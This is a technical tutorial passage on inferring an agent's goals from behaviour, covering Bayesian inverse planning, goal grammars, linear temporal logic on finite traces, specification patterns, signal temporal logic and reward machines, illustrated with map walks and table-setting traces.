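# Inferring goals written as temporal logic formulas or short programs

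## From a list of goals to a grammar of goals

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it did. Psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the ability to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. Computer scientists write programs to do it and call it goal recognition, and roboticists need it when a person teaches a robot a task by demonstration. The observer starts with a set of goals that might explain the behaviour, called the goal hypothesis space, and looks for the one that explains it best. For a long time, researchers wrote this set by hand as a short list. Newer methods replace the list with a grammar, a finite set of rules that builds larger expressions from smaller ones. The grammar can generate an unlimited number of goals, written as logical formulas or short programs.

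Suppose a map has three marked places, A, B and C, and someone walks to A, then to C, and stops. She may have wanted only to reach C and happened to pass through A on the way. She may have wanted to visit both places in any order, or A first and then C, as when one has to fetch a key before opening a door. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, showed people a scene of this kind, where the candidate goals also included a more unusual one, to visit either A or B first and then C. The walk satisfies all four goals, so logic alone rules out none of them.

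### Weighing goals with Bayes' rule

What the observer can do is weigh them. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of this behaviour given that goal. Dividing their product by the sum of the same products over every goal in the hypothesis space gives the posterior, the probability of the goal given the behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) also conditions every term on the environment, because a detour around a wall is much stronger evidence about the goal when the wall has a gap in it. Inverse planning means inferring a goal by working out which goal would have led a roughly efficient planner to act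 as observed.

This example applies the rule to the walk from A to C, using invented numbers. Someone who wants only C would rarely go by way of A, so that goal gets a likelihood of 0.02. Someone who must visit A before C would nearly always take this walk, so that goal gets 0.8. Someone who wants to visit both places in any order could just as well have started with C, so that goal gets half as much, 0.4. The table shows the calculation under two priors and leaves out the fourth goal.

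| Goal | Likelihood | Prior 1 | Posterior 1 | Prior 2 | Posterior 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3% | 0.50 | 4% |
| A and C, any order | 0.40 | 0.25 | 32% | 0.45 | 78% |
| A, then C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.05 | 17% |

The goal with the highest posterior is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) goal, or the MAP formula when goals are formulas. Under the first prior, the MAP goal is "A, then C". An observer who thinks strict orderings are rare starts from the second prior and, with equally correct arithmetic, concludes from the same walk that order did not matter.

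Choosing the hypothesis space is a second way of deciding the answer in advance, because the sum in the denominator includes only goals in that space. A goal outside it starts with probability zero and stays at zero however many walks are observed.

### From raw states to traces

Behaviour reaches an observer as raw states: coordinates, joint angles, camera images. Few people would state a goal in those terms. Between the states and the goals stands a vocabulary of atomic propositions, basic statements such as "the plate is on the table" or "she is at A", each true or false at any moment. A labelling function takes a raw state and returns the propositions that hold in it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, write this as $\alpha = f(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the system at one instant and $\alpha$ is a string of $n$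 zeros and ones, one for each proposition. Applying $f$ at every step turns the behaviour into a trace. The walk might become

$$\varnothing,\ \varnothing,\ \{A\},\ \varnothing,\ \varnothing,\ \{C\}$$

where $\varnothing$ marks a step at which no proposition holds. When somebody produces a trace by doing the task, and the observer takes it as evidence of the goal, it is a demonstration.

The choice of labelling function can change which formulas fit a walk. In the simulated navigation task that Shah and colleagues built, a proposition becomes true once the agent comes within a set tolerance of a point of interest. Suppose our walker gets no closer to A than three metres. She counts as having visited A if the tolerance is five metres but not if it is one metre, in which case "A, then C" no longer fits her walk.

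The choice of propositions matters just as much. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small office world in which an agent fetches coffee, collects mail and delivers both, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The vocabulary has a symbol for each of these events and for four marked locations. Without the symbol for decorations, two runs that differ only in whether the agent breaks decorations would produce identical traces. No goal language built on that vocabulary, however rich, could then express "deliver the coffee without breaking anything".

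Much of the work on goal inference takes the labelling function as given. Shah and colleagues, for example, assume that the observer knows all the propositions and the function that computes them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats both the labelling function and the goal as unknown, and represents the goal as a finite-state machine that emits reward. Even when the labelling function is known, the trace may be wrong because sensors fail or data go missing. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) address this in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*. They group each recorded trace with possible traces that differ from it in only a few entries (a small Hamming distance), then look for a small formula that fits at least one trace in every group.

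### Why a list of target states runs out

The simplest goal hypothesis space for the map is the list A, B, C. Each goal is a single state of the world to be reached, and the observer asks which of the three the walker was heading for. The most basic model that Baker and colleagues tested works this way, although they call its notion of a goal "clearly too inflexible" for the goals people attribute to one another. Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. If every goal is a single fixed destination, the model can explain this only as a particularly noisy pursuit of her destination, so the observer concludes that she is bad at getting there. Baker and colleagues therefore also built a model in which goals can change on the way, and one in which the agent can have a subgoal before the final goal, such as dropping a letter in a mailbox.

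Several common kinds of goal do not fit into a list of end states:

- Order. The walk through A to C and the walk straight to C finish in the same place.
- Alternatives. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues describe Bob, who wants breakfast and can cook at home or go to a café. These are different end states that satisfy one desire, and once he has eaten, the other options lose their appeal.
- Prohibitions. An aircraft that must stay out of a no-fly zone lands at the same airport whether or not it obeyed. The breach happened halfway and may leave no mark on the final state.
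- Conditions. "Grant every request that arrives" calls for action only when a request comes. An operating system with this goal should run indefinitely, so there is no final state to list.

Goal recognition kept the restriction for a long time. According to *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023), existing approaches assumed that a goal was a conjunction of facts that must all hold in one final state. The paper instead expresses goals as formulas about whole finite sequences of states. These formulas can describe more kinds of goals, but the observer still chooses from a given list of hypotheses.

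One can defend target states by enlarging the state. If the state includes a flag that goes up once the walker has been at A, then "A, then C" becomes the ordinary target of being at C with the flag up. This works quite generally. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that if a reward depends on the agent's history in a way that a finite-state machine can track, it depends only on the present once the state includes the machine's memory. But an observer has to know which flags to add. Each flag serves particular goals, so choosing the flags already means choosing which goals to consider.

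A fixed list of candidate goals can leave out the one a person is actually pursuing. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which observers watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. Earlier versions supplied 5 to 20 candidate words, but this one allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which came to between 145 and 807 words depending on the scene. Exact inference has to simulate the stacker's planning for every candidate, so the computation grows in proportion to their number. The words in a dictionary are at least finite, whereas people can keep inventing new goals. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) retells the case of Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every spot of one grocery store's car park, which no sensible list of reasons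 for driving to a grocery store would have included.

Davidson and colleagues also measured how varied such goals are. They collected 98 single-player games that people invented for a simulated child's bedroom and translated them by hand into programs. Ignoring which particular object each structure mentioned, they found 126 distinct structures in the programs. Half of these occurred only once, while the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences. Asking people to invent games encourages novelty, so everyday errands would probably produce fewer rare structures. Still, the pattern suits a method that stores parts and recombines them better than a list, which can only repeat whole goals.

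### A few rules, endlessly many goals

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues use three ways of combining simple goals, And, Or and Then. For the map, one can write their grammar in four lines:

- goal → A, B or C
- goal → (goal **and** goal)
- goal → (goal **or** goal)
- goal → (goal **then** goal)

The arrow means "may become". We start with the word "goal" and keep replacing it until none is left. For example, *goal* can become *(goal then goal)*, then *((goal or goal) then goal)*, and finally *((A or B) then C)*, the odd candidate from the walk. Because "goal" appears on both sides of the rules, there is no limit on how long the result can be.

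There are 3 expressions with no connective, 27 with one, 486 with two, 10,935 with three and 275,562 with four. Many of these express the same goal, as "A and B" and "B and A" do, but removing the duplicates still leaves infinitely many expressions.

So far the grammar only produces strings. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) point out that each combination of symbols needs a matching combination of meanings. We can define the meanings for the four rules above in terms of traces. A trace satisfies "A" if A holds at some step. It satisfies "X and Y" if it satisfies both, and "X or Y" if it satisfies at least one. It satisfies "X then Y" if we can cut it into two pieces so that the first satisfies X and the second satisfies Y.

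The walk satisfies ((A or B) then C). Cutting the trace after the third step leaves a first piece that contains A, which satisfies "A or B", and a second piece that contains C. A walk from C to A fails because no C comes after an A or a B. Nobody had to define this goal or store its meaning in advance, because the grammar is compositional, which means that the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and the rules that join them. An observer can also use that meaning to predict behavior. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues give the example of a desire for either coffee and milk or just tea, followed by a scone. They derive exactly three ways to proceed: tea and then the scone, or coffee and milk in either order and then the scone.

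*Causality in the human niche* (2025) recommends that machines which learn from human demonstrations express rewards in this compositional form. It argues that human goals have the same structure, citing Velez-Ginorio and colleagues. In their experiment, 33 participants judged an agent that moved among three places. This is decent evidence that people interpret simple movements this way, but weak support for a claim about human goals in general.

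An infinite set of goals can still leave some goals out. The four-line grammar has no "not", so it can't express "reach C and keep out of B". Velez-Ginorio and colleagues acknowledge that people probably also use If, Any and Not. Temporal logics can express many of the missing goals. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives tasks to robots using a grammar with seven rules: a basic predicate, "not", "and", "or", and time-limited versions of "eventually", "always" and "until".

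### Four working parts and three origins

Grammar-based goal inference has four parts. The goal language consists of the propositions and the grammar, and determines which goals can be inferred. The prior assigns a probability to each expression in that language. Nobody can set infinitely many probabilities by hand, so a common solution is to attach probabilities to the grammar's rules, which tends to favour short expressions. The likelihood connects each goal to behaviour, either by simulating an agent that plans for the goal or, more crudely, by checking whether the trace satisfies it. The search is needed to find the probable expressions, because the sum in Bayes' rule now runs over infinitely many expressions and no computer can list them all. A fault in one part can be mistaken for a result from another. For example, if the search never reaches the true goal, the goal's absence from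 the answer looks the same as evidence against it.

The oldest of these ideas comes from program verification. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, treated a run of a program as a sequence of states and concentrated on two kinds of property. An invariance holds throughout the run, for example that two processes never enter their critical sections together. An eventuality guarantees that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, as when a system grants each request. Explicit clock variables could express any dependency on time, but Pnueli preferred a language limited to what useful properties need. He also noted that the framework covered programs that drive robots, though all his examples concern ordinary software. Verification checks whether every run satisfies a given formula, whereas goal inference searches for the formula from a few runs.

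The idea of using a grammar to generate hypotheses came from cognitive science. Goodman and colleagues used one to explain how people learn a category from a few examples. They point out that earlier Bayesian models, which assumed a fixed space of simple concepts, showed how to learn within that space but not where it came from or how a learner might get beyond it. Their model generates logical rules from a small set of features and connectives. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues applied the approach to desires, replacing the features with places and adding the connective Then.

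The practical problem came from robotics, where it is called learning from demonstration. Most methods there learned a reward function or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Shah and colleagues, in a 2018 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, started from the observation that a human apprentice can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before being able to do it well. They wanted a robot to learn that yes-or-no judgement, called a specification, and they wrote it as a formula in linear temporal logic, a logic of sequences that they credit to Pnueli. Research on concept learning inspired their preferred likelihood. One of their two test tasks was setting a dinner table.

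## Linear temporal logic as a language for goals

The And, Or and Then grammar has no way to express "reach C and keep out of B". Linear temporal logic (LTL) has one, because it includes "not" and because its formulas describe the whole course of a trace. Five rules generate all of them, with $p$ standing for any atomic proposition:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid \mathbf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$$

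The bars separate alternatives, as the separate lines did in the map grammar. The symbols stand for "not" ($\neg$), "or" ($\lor$), "next" ($\mathbf{X}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$). Everything else is an abbreviation. "$a$ and $b$", written $a \land b$, is short for $\neg(\neg a \lor \neg b)$; "if $a$ then $b$", written $a \to b$, is short for $\neg a \lor b$; and "true" is short for $p \lor \neg p$. Two more abbreviations give the operators that goals use most:

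$$\mathbf{F}\,\varphi = \text{true}\;\mathbf{U}\;\varphi \quad \text{(eventually)} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\varphi = \neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg\varphi \quad \text{(always)}$$

The first definition works because "true" puts no condition on the earlier steps, so the only requirement is that $\varphi$ eventually holds. The second defines "always" as never reaching a step where $\varphi$ fails. The goal missing from the map is then $\mathbf{F}\,C \land \mathbf{G}\,\neg B$.

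### When a formula holds

Demonstrations end, so most work on learning goals from them uses LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, number the steps from 0 to *last* and define what it takes for a formula to hold at step $i$:

- $p$ holds at $i$ if the trace lists $p$ at that step.
- $\neg\varphi$ holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi \lor \psi$ holds if at least one of the two does.
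- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ holds at $i$ if $i$ is not the last step and $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds at $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ between $i$ and *last* (both included), and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

The formula $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step, and $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to the end of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

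The clause for "until" requires $\psi$ to happen. Logicians call this the strong until, and use a weak until, $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$, for cases where $\varphi$ may hold to the end without $\psi$ happening. The clause does not require $\varphi$ to hold at step $j$ itself, so someone who puts a plate and a bowl down in the same step satisfies "no bowl until the plate is down". *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) words "until" slightly more strictly, with $\varphi$ holding at step $j$ as well, so the same person would fail. The difference can matter in practice, because a camera that records one frame per second could easily merge a quick plate and a quick bowl into one step.

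### Evaluating two traces by hand

An example vocabulary has three propositions: *plate* (the plate is on the table), *bowl* (the bowl is on the table) and *touch* (a hand is on the centrepiece). In trace 1, someone puts down the plate, waits one step and then puts down the bowl. In trace 2, someone puts down the bowl, pushes the centrepiece aside and then puts down the plate.

- Trace 1: $\varnothing,\ \{plate\},\ \{plate\},\ \{plate, bowl\}$
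- Trace 2: $\varnothing,\ \{bowl\},\ \{bowl, touch\},\ \{plate, bowl\}$

"No bowl until the plate is down" is $\neg bowl\;\mathbf{U}\;plate$. "Eventually the bowl is down" is $\mathbf{F}\,bowl$, and "the centrepiece is never touched" is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$.

They are easiest to evaluate backwards from the last step. At the last step, $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds only if $\psi$ does. At any earlier step, it holds if $\psi$ holds now, or if $\varphi$ holds now and the until-formula holds at the next step. Likewise, at any earlier step, an "eventually" formula holds if its condition holds now or the formula itself holds at the next step, and an "always" formula holds if its condition holds now and the formula itself holds at the next step. In the table, 1 means that the formula holds at that step.

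| Formula | Trace 1, step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Trace 2, step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg bowl\;\mathbf{U}\;plate$ | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{F}\,bowl$ | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$ | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In trace 1 the plate is down at steps 3, 2 and 1, so the first formula holds at each of them. Step 0 has neither a plate nor a bowl, and the formula holds at step 1, so it also holds at step 0. In trace 2 the plate is down at step 3, so the formula holds there. Steps 2 and 1 have a bowl and no plate, so it fails at both. Step 0 has neither, and the formula fails at step 1, so it also fails at step 0.

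The second formula holds at step 3 of both traces because the bowl is down, so it also holds at every earlier step. The third holds throughout trace 1, where nobody touches the centrepiece. In trace 2 it holds at step 3 but fails at step 2, because the hand touches the centrepiece, and therefore fails at steps 1 and 0. Trace 1 therefore satisfies all three formulas, and trace 2 satisfies only the second.

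In the last column, all three formulas hold at step 3 of trace 2, although the bowl came too early and someone moved the centrepiece. Whether a formula built from these operators holds at a given step depends only on that step and later ones, so if the recording had started at step 3, trace 2 would have satisfied all three.

### Traces without a last step

Pnueli was interested in programs that never stop, and standard LTL uses infinite traces. The clauses stay the same except that every step now has a next one and the $j$ in "until" can lie any distance ahead. Over infinite traces, "not next $p$" and "next not $p$" are equivalent. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes that they are not equivalent over finite traces. At the last step, the first is true and the second is false. LTLf therefore often includes a second, weak "next", which *LeanLTL*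 (2025) summarizes as true at the end of the trace.

Moving from infinite to finite traces changes the meaning much more when a formula combines "always" with "eventually". On an infinite trace, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,A$ means that the agent keeps returning to A forever, which is a reasonable goal for a patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it only means that the agent is at A at the last step. $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,A$ means the same on a finite trace, although on an infinite trace it means that the agent eventually stays at A forever. An observer who copies the patrol formula into LTLf would therefore accept a trace in which a robot visits A only once, at the last step.

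Unlike LTL over infinite traces, LTLf can refer to the last step. The formula $\neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{true}$ holds only there, so "finish at C" is $\mathbf{F}(C \land \neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{true})$. Goals given as lists of target states are therefore a small subset of the goals LTLf can express.

### Patterns that cover most specifications

A goal that can be expressed in LTL may still be hard to write down. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. The LTL formula for this has five nested untils. They suspected that engineers need only a few kinds of formula in practice, so they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including communication protocols, avionics and databases, and sorted them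 by hand into a short catalogue of patterns. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted one of the patterns. The table shows the five most common patterns, with formulas from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the web page that accompanies the catalogue.

| Pattern | Formula | Example at the dinner table | Count in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | $\mathbf{G}(p \to \mathbf{F}\,s)$ | Someone wipes up every spill | 245 |
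| Universality (always) | $\mathbf{G}\,p$ | The candle stays lit | 119 |
| Absence (never) | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg p$ | Nobody touches the centrepiece | 85 |
| Existence (eventually) | $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | The bowl gets to the table | 26 |
| Precedence | $\neg p\;\mathbf{W}\;s$ | No bowl before the plate | 26 |

These formulas apply to the whole trace, as about 80% of the specifications did. The others applied a pattern to only part of the trace. For instance, "Nobody touches the centrepiece before the guests arrive" is $\mathbf{F}\,guests \to (\neg touch\;\mathbf{U}\;guests)$.

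The 92% is probably a slight overestimate. More than half of the specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, who wrote 139 of them after the catalogue existed. All 139 fitted. Without them the share is 372 out of 416, or 89%, which is still high. Of the later specifications, 33% covered only part of a run, compared with 5% of those the same group had written before. People who had the catalogue seem to have written the kinds of requirement it made easy. Their projects may explain some of the difference, but it is still a reason to be careful about treating the frequencies as facts about what people want.

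A larger reason for care is that all of these are requirements on computer systems. Shah and colleagues applied the patterns to tasks such as setting a table, and argue that combinations of "always", "eventually" and an ordering between subtasks cover many of them. The response pattern, by far the most common in the survey, is not among the three. This makes sense because a server has to handle requests for as long as it runs, while someone setting a table has a short list of things to do. An observer who used the survey's counts as a prior for household goals would expect nearly half of them to be standing duties to react to something.

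The catalogue and Shah and colleagues also define precedence differently. The catalogue uses the weak until, so a table that stays empty satisfies "no bowl before the plate". Shah and colleagues use the strong until, which an empty table fails because the plate is never placed. Their ordering formula therefore includes an "eventually" for the first item.

The response pattern can also be written in several ways. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a robot that should deliver whatever it picks up. The obvious formula is $\mathbf{G}(pickup \to \mathbf{F}\,deliver)$. Because "eventually" includes the present, this formula accepts a trace in which pickup and delivery happen in the same step, which the paper's simulated user rejects. Requiring the delivery to come later rules out that trace but still accepts two pickups followed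 by one delivery, which the user also rejects. The formula that matches the user's intention is $\mathbf{G}(pickup \to \mathbf{X}(\neg pickup\;\mathbf{U}\;deliver))$. All three formulas accept a trace in which the robot picks up one object and then delivers it, so a demonstration of that kind can't distinguish them.

### Safety and liveness

Some goals prohibit something, and others require something to happen eventually. Computer scientists call these safety and liveness properties. A finite observation can show that a safety property has been violated, but it can never show this for a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both precisely for infinite traces, treating a property as a set of such traces. A property is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The centrepiece is never touched"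 is a safety property, because once a hand has touched the centrepiece, nothing that happens afterwards can make the statement true. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the trace in the set. "The bowl eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because the bowl may still arrive as long as the evening goes on.

Many properties are neither. But Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is their own example. In the notation used here:

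$$\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi \;=\; (\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi) \land \mathbf{F}\,\psi$$

"No bowl until the plate is down" combines a prohibition (no bowl while there is no plate) and a requirement (the plate must come at some point). The catalogue's precedence pattern includes only the prohibition.

Now suppose that an observer sees only the beginning of a behaviour that never ends. A three-valued version of LTL fits this situation. In the form that Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse, a formula is true of a beginning if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. For the main patterns this works out as follows:

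- "Always $p$" becomes false at the first step without $p$. It never becomes true, because the next step could always break it.
- "Eventually $p$" becomes true at the first $p$ and never becomes false.
- "$p$ until $q$" can go either way. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) points out that after a run of $p$'s, a $q$ would settle the matter one way and a step with neither would settle it the other way. At our empty table, the next object to arrive decides.
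- "Every $p$ gets an $s$" stays undecided forever. Someone may yet wipe up an old spill, and there may always be a new one that nobody wipes up.

This assumes that the observer knows nothing about what the system can do. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which such knowledge lets the observer confirm an "always" formula. A system emits either one signal *r* or one error, and after that nothing of interest happens. An observer who knows this and sees *r* can conclude that no error will ever occur. Similarly, an observer who knows that the host has locked the untouched centrepiece in a cupboard and thrown away the key can be almost certain that "never touched" will hold.

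### Learning from demonstrations that end

A demonstration is usually a finished piece of behaviour rather than part of an endless one. LTLf treats the trace as complete, so every formula is either true or false of it, and the observer has to know whether the demonstrator had finished. If a video breaks off before the bowl arrives, $\mathbf{F}\,bowl$ is false under LTLf, and the observer may drop a goal that the demonstrator was about to achieve. Under the three-valued reading, the formula is undecided. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a middle course used by some monitoring tools, which report "presumably true" for a prohibition not yet broken and "presumably false" for a requirement not yet met.

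Even with a complete trace, prohibitions are harder to learn than requirements. Trace 1 satisfies "never touch the centrepiece". With a larger vocabulary, it would also satisfy "never light the candle", "never sit down" and, since nobody spilled anything, "wipe up every spill". Adding twenty irrelevant events that did not occur to the vocabulary adds twenty prohibitions that fit the trace, whereas an "eventually" formula fits only if its event occurred. More demonstrations rule out the prohibitions that some demonstrator happens to break, but not those that nobody has reason to break, whether or not anyone cares about them.

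Examples of failure help here. In their 2019 paper, Shah and colleagues extended their earlier model, which learned only from acceptable demonstrations, to use unacceptable ones too. Fahim and colleagues likewise use a set of good traces and a set of bad ones. But a label applies to the whole trace, so if a host marks trace 2 as unacceptable, the fault could be the early bowl, the hand on the centrepiece or both. To find out, the observer would need a trace with only one of these faults.

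### Why the current state is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a reward usually depends on the current state. Can such a reward express "no bowl until the plate is down"? For traces 1 and 2 it can: a fine for every step with a bowl and no plate would punish trace 2 and leave trace 1 alone. The trick stops working as soon as things can also leave the table. Consider two more traces:

- Trace 3: $\varnothing,\ \{plate\},\ \{plate, bowl\},\ \{bowl\}$
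- Trace 4: $\varnothing,\ \{bowl\},\ \{plate, bowl\},\ \{plate\}$

In trace 3, someone sets the plate, adds the bowl and then takes the plate away, which satisfies the formula. In trace 4 the bowl comes first, which violates it. Both traces pass through the same four states, once each, so if we assign a reward to each state and add them up, the totals are always equal. A reward of this kind therefore can't rank trace 3 higher. Discounting later rewards could give trace 3 a higher total, but only if a plate alone has a higher reward than a bowl alone, which is a different preference.

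The reward lacks a record of the past. For this formula, one extra variable with three values is enough. It starts at "waiting", changes to "satisfied" when the plate is down, and changes to "broken" if there is a bowl and still no plate. Once it is "satisfied" or "broken", it never changes again. Adding this variable to the state, like the flag for having been at A, lets an ordinary reward express the goal. Finite-state machines can keep the memory that any LTLf formula needs, and reward machines build on this. A formula helps the observer by determining which flags to add.

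### What the logic leaves out

Some simple goals have no LTLf formula. The standard example is that $p$ happens an even number of times. The formula $\mathbf{F}(p \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,p)$ expresses "at least twice", and longer formulas handle any fixed number. A machine with two states can track whether the count is odd or even by switching at every occurrence, but LTLf cannot express this repeated switching. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic over finite sequences can express, which excludes requirements such as "the trace has an even number of steps". They propose an extension, LDLf, that can express these requirements by allowing regular expressions inside formulas. Testing whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class for LDLf as for LTLf.

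This may not matter much for human goals. A person who flips a light switch an even number of times presumably wants the lamp to end up as it was, and a proposition for the lamp's state can express that without counting.

Another gap seems more relevant to what people want. De Giacomo and Vardi remark in passing that a logic of this kind describes only the run that happened, not the other runs that were possible. "Always leave room so that a late guest could join" is an ordinary wish, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether a guest could have joined unless the vocabulary already has a proposition for it.

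The limitation that roboticists run into most often is that a formula has no degrees. A hand that brushes the centrepiece for a moment violates $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$ just as much as one that knocks it to the floor. Signal temporal logic (STL) was designed for continuous quantities and gives finer answers. It replaces atomic propositions with comparisons on real-valued signals, such as "the distance $d$ from the hand to the centrepiece is more than 5 cm", and puts time limits on the operators, so that $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}$ means "within ten seconds". It also gives each formula a number, usually called its robustness, which measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates it:

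- For $d > 5$, the margin at a given moment is $d - 5$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The trace satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. Suppose the hand is 12, 9, 6 and 8 cm away at four successive moments. The margins for $d > 5$ are 7, 4, 1 and 3 cm, so "always more than 5 cm away" holds with a margin of 1 cm, the smallest of the four. If the third distance were 4 cm instead of 6, the margin would be −1 cm.

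These numbers depend on some debatable choices. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so a hand that comes too close once gets the same score as one that stays equally close all evening. "And" can compare centimetres with degrees or seconds, and then which part of the goal determines the score depends on the units.

STL also lets the observer learn thresholds. In the earlier example of the walk past A, the labelling function fixed in advance how near counts as a visit. In STL the formula contains this threshold, as in $\mathbf{F}(\text{distance to A} < c)$. Shah and colleagues cite several earlier methods that search for the formula and infer such propositions from the demonstrations at the same time. The observer then doesn't have to choose a threshold beforehand, but she could infer a $c$ so large that every walk on the map counts as a visit to A. She therefore needs a prior over thresholds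 as well as over formulas.

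## Automata and scoring programs as goals

LTLf cannot express that something happens an even number of times. STL measures the margin by which a trace meets a condition, but not how often it does so. Two richer goal languages fill these gaps: finite automata, and short programs that count events and do arithmetic. The table begins with the map grammar, and each later row gives an example of a goal that the language in the row above cannot express.

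| Goal language | Example |
|---|---|
| And, Or and Then | Visit A or B, then C |
| LTLf | Reach C and keep out of B |
| Finite automata | Give the serving tray a multiple of four quarter turns |
| Programs with counters and arithmetic | Put out as many forks as knives |

If a trace satisfies one of the map grammar's goals, it still does after we insert extra steps anywhere, because the original places still occur in the same order. For example, if a walk to C satisfies a goal, so does the same walk with a detour through B.

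LTLf can express everything the map grammar can, though sometimes at greater length. *Causality in the human niche* gives the example of cooking, which requires ingredients that one may acquire in any order. In the map grammar this is "(flour and eggs) then cook". The direct translation into LTLf has to list both orders:

$$\mathbf{F}(flour \land \mathbf{F}(eggs \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,cook)) \;\lor\; \mathbf{F}(eggs \land \mathbf{F}(flour \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,cook))$$

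With four ingredients it would list 24.

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the current step of the trace. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step. Suppose the dinner table has a rotating tray, and the host wants it to end up facing the way it did at the start. If the only event in the vocabulary is a quarter turn in a fixed direction, an automaton with four states can track the tray by moving to the next state at every turn. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, so automata can express every goal that LTLf can.

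Finite automata cannot compare two counts that have no upper limit. For example, a machine with ten states cannot always check whether a table has as many forks as knives. There are eleven traces in which someone puts out 0 to 10 forks and no knives, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If those two have three and seven forks, the machine gives the same verdict on both after three knives are added, although only the first table has equal numbers. A program with a counter can make this comparison correctly.

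The argument applies only if traces can be of unlimited length. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, prove that if episodes have a maximum length, a finite automaton that emits rewards can reproduce any reward function with finitely many values, however it depends on the history. It can also approximate any other bounded reward function to any desired accuracy, by rounding the rewards to a fine enough grid. The proof in effect gives every possible history its own states. With two propositions there are four possible labels per step, so 20 steps allow $4^{20}$ histories, about 1.1 trillion. Comparing the numbers of forks and knives takes far fewer states, because the automaton only has to track the difference between the two counts. If people add at most one of each per step, 41 states are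 enough for 20 steps. A program needs only one counter, however long the dinner lasts. For behaviour of limited length, the practical difference between automata and programs is therefore the length of a goal's description, which matters a good deal to an observer whose prior favours short expressions.

### From a formula to a reward machine

To turn an LTLf formula into an automaton, we can let each state stand for what the rest of the trace must still do. For example, the goal "A, then C" is $\mathbf{F}(A \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,C)$. At the start, the trace must satisfy the whole formula, and a step without A leaves this requirement unchanged. After a step with A, the rest of the trace must either reach C or visit A again and then reach C. Both options include reaching C, so the requirement simplifies to $\mathbf{F}\,C$. Once C occurs, nothing more is required.

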